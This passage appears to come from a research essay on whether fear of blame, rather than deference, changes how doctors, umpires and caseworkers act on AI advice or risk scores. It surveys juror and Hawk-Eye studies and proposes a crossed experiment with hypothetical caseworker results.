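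German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors. The doctors rated other doctors more generously than laypeople did, but they too rated rejecting standard advice lower than accepting it (5.31 against 6.03).

### Rejecting a warning or a reassurance

The AI results in the radiology experiment that Brown University describes are closer to a warning or a reassurance than a dose recommendation is. Jurors blamed a radiologist much more for missing a brain bleed when the AI had found it, and only slightly less when the AI had missed it too. In the experiment's other case, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

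In both cases the radiologist wrongly found nothing, so Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, describe the study as one about a false negative. Jurors never judged a radiologist who rejected the AI's reassurance and raised a false alarm, so the results cannot show whether people punish rejecting a warning more than rejecting a reassurance.

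An experiment could test whether fear of contradicting a machine favours caution by asking jurors to judge two versions of a stroke case. The patient needs a drug that dissolves clots but makes bleeding worse. In one version, the AI warns of a bleed, the radiologist disagrees, and the drug injures the patient. In the other, the AI finds no bleed and the radiologist wrongly reports one, so the patient goes without the drug and the stroke leaves them disabled. If jurors blamed both radiologists equally, this fear would not by itself favour caution. It still might outside the experiment, because patients and families are more likely to sue over an injury they can trace to a decision.

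Blame may also depend on how the AI fits into a doctor's work, according to a follow-up study described in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In the study's scenario, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice instead of once. A doctor who knew this could protect themselves by recording a second look, without deferring to the AI.

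Doctors' decisions depend on the blame they expect, which may differ from the blame jurors would assign. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist imagines a colleague who trusts the machine and whose patient then dies by suicide, and concludes, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". A doctor who thinks this way expects a low score to do little to protect them from blame. Other doctors in the study worried about their legal position if they disagreed with the AI.

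### Tennis umpires under review

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studies tennis officials whose calls can be reviewed by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a call and have the stadium screen show whether it was right. Officials can fear contradicting the system, but they can't defer to it because they make the call before they see its output. Any change in their calls must therefore come from knowing that a review might follow.

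The system had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could count mistakes in 109 matches without challenges and 589 with them. Before challenges began, officials wrongly called "in" about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line. This rate rose by 8.6 percentage points once players could challenge. For balls up to 20 millimetres inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points. Overall accuracy near the line did not detectably change.

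When a challenge overturns a wrong "in" call, the challenger ordinarily wins the point. Overturning a wrong "out" call is more awkward because the call has already stopped the rally, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Officials seem to have been avoiding these awkward reversals. They had not simply moved towards the calls least likely to be overturned, since challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls and only 22% of wrong "out" calls.

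Calling more balls in looks like self-protection, but it could be justified. A challenge can fully correct a wrong "in" call, but a wrong "out" call stops a rally that cannot be resumed. Once players can challenge calls, even an umpire who cares only about a fair result therefore has a reason to let play continue on close balls. Almog and colleagues also mention learning, embarrassment and pressure from supervisors as possible causes, although a leading official told them that umpires had not been instructed to call more balls in.

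The tournaments with and without challenges differed in other ways. Among events observed under both systems, the shift towards "in" calls was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. Changes within matches give some further support. Officials called more of the later close balls in after a challenge overturned an "out" call, and fewer after one overturned an "in" call. The response to an overturned "out" call was stronger.

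A child-protection agency could create a similar situation by hiding scores from caseworkers but showing them to reviewers. Caseworkers could not defer to scores they had not seen, so any change in their decisions would have to come from the prospect of review.

### Varying the score and the blame together

Researchers need to vary the score and the blame independently, in a crossed design, as in the proposed audit of opioid prescribing. If they vary only the score while people expect to answer for their decisions, they cannot distinguish deference from defensive caution. If they vary only the blame, they can detect self-protection but cannot tell whether a score adds to the fear of blame.

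Suppose 480 hotline caseworkers read the same report about a child. A third see no score, a third a low score of 0.05, and a third a high score of 0.35. Half of each group answer anonymously. The other half know that a supervisor will learn what happened to the child, then read their decision alongside any score they saw, and may ask them to defend it. This makes six groups of 80.

The table shows how many of each 80 caseworkers would investigate under each explanation. Their initial risk estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 0.40, and their ordinary threshold for investigating is 0.20. Caseworkers who defer give equal weight to the score and their own estimate. Under review, those who fear blame have a threshold of 0.10 without a score and 0.05 after a high score, but a low score protects them enough from blame that they return to 0.20. Those with justified caution have a threshold of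 0.05 throughout, and they also give equal weight to the score and their own estimate. In the last row, any score makes caseworkers weigh risk more heavily, which lowers their threshold to 0.10 without changing their estimates.

| | Anonymous, no score | Anonymous, low score | Anonymous, high score | Reviewed, no score | Reviewed, low score | Reviewed, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 40 | 10 | 70 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
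| Defensive caution | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| Deference and defensive caution | 40 | 10 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 80 |
| Justified caution | 70 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| More weight on risk | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

If caseworkers only defer to the score, a supervisor's review would not change their decisions. Caseworkers who are influenced only by defensive caution would respond to the score only when a supervisor reviews their decisions. If a low score increased investigations, caseworkers would probably be reacting to the presence of a score rather than its value.

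The results are easiest to misread when deference and defensive caution operate together. A high score then leads to 30 more investigations among anonymous caseworkers but only 20 more among reviewed ones. The increase is smaller under review because all 80 reviewed caseworkers who saw a high score investigated, so the number could not rise further. This can be mistaken for evidence that review made the score less influential. Researchers should therefore include some reports that look very safe and ask caseworkers to estimate the risk. If caseworkers who put the risk at 0.08 investigate under review but not anonymously, review has lowered their threshold, regardless of how the score affected their estimates.

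In another group, the supervisor would see the caseworkers' decisions but not the scores. A general fear of missing harm would still affect them, but a fear of contradicting the score would not.

Some recent experiments come close to this design. In the image-classification experiment described earlier, Almog varied whether a reviewer would see how people had used AI advice. Almog and colleagues mention another of Almog's experiments from 2025, in which workers used AI less and performed worse when an evaluator could see their reliance on it. Both experiments concern embarrassment about depending on a machine, which should make people less responsive to both high and low scores, whereas fear of contradicting a warning should make them more responsive to high scores.

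### Blame in invented cases

Lawyers who take part in such experiments won't be sued over what happens to Jonas, so the experiments are weaker evidence about fear of blame but more useful evidence about deference. If a high score changes participants' answers even when they have nothing to lose, the effect doesn't require fear of blame. But if an experiment like this found no sign of fear, that would be little evidence about how a caseworker would act if their job were at stake.

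Some participants may answer as they would at work, with the same fears, while others may try to give the answer they think the researcher wants. Trail's second set of questions began "Given the new predictive risk modeling score", which is close to an invitation to reconsider. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) argues that an experiment's design can affect how easily an algorithm sways people, and so distort estimates of the algorithm's effect.

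Skeem, Scurich and Monahan expected weaker effects in real courtrooms, where judges have fuller files and deal with the parties in person. The modest changes in Dane County and the near-absence of an effect in university admissions suggest they were right. Vignettes can show that a score can change decisions, but they are a poor guide to how often scores do so in practice.

The lack of real blame matters less for mock jurors, because real jurors also judge a stranger's decision from other people's accounts and have little to lose themselves. However, real jurors hear competing experts and deliberate together, and many malpractice claims settle before trial. Tobia and colleagues argue that the verdict both sides expect still influences those settlements. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) also treats liability as likely to influence whether doctors follow AI advice.

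Jurors also know that the patient came to harm, which the doctor could not know when deciding. A doctor who is almost certain that a patient is safe has little reason to fear even a hostile jury. Results from malpractice cases may also not apply to judges and caseworkers, since the public might blame an official for relying on a machine at all.

Researchers can expose participants to mild but real blame. Almog's participants relied less on the AI because of a video call that could not affect their pay. An agency could have its own supervisors review a random share of practice cases and keep the results out of staff records. Such mild pressure may have no effect, as happened when Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable. Researchers should therefore ask participants afterwards whether they had expected to defend their decisions. Without that check, a crossed experiment might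 find no effect of fear only because participants were not afraid of the supervisor.
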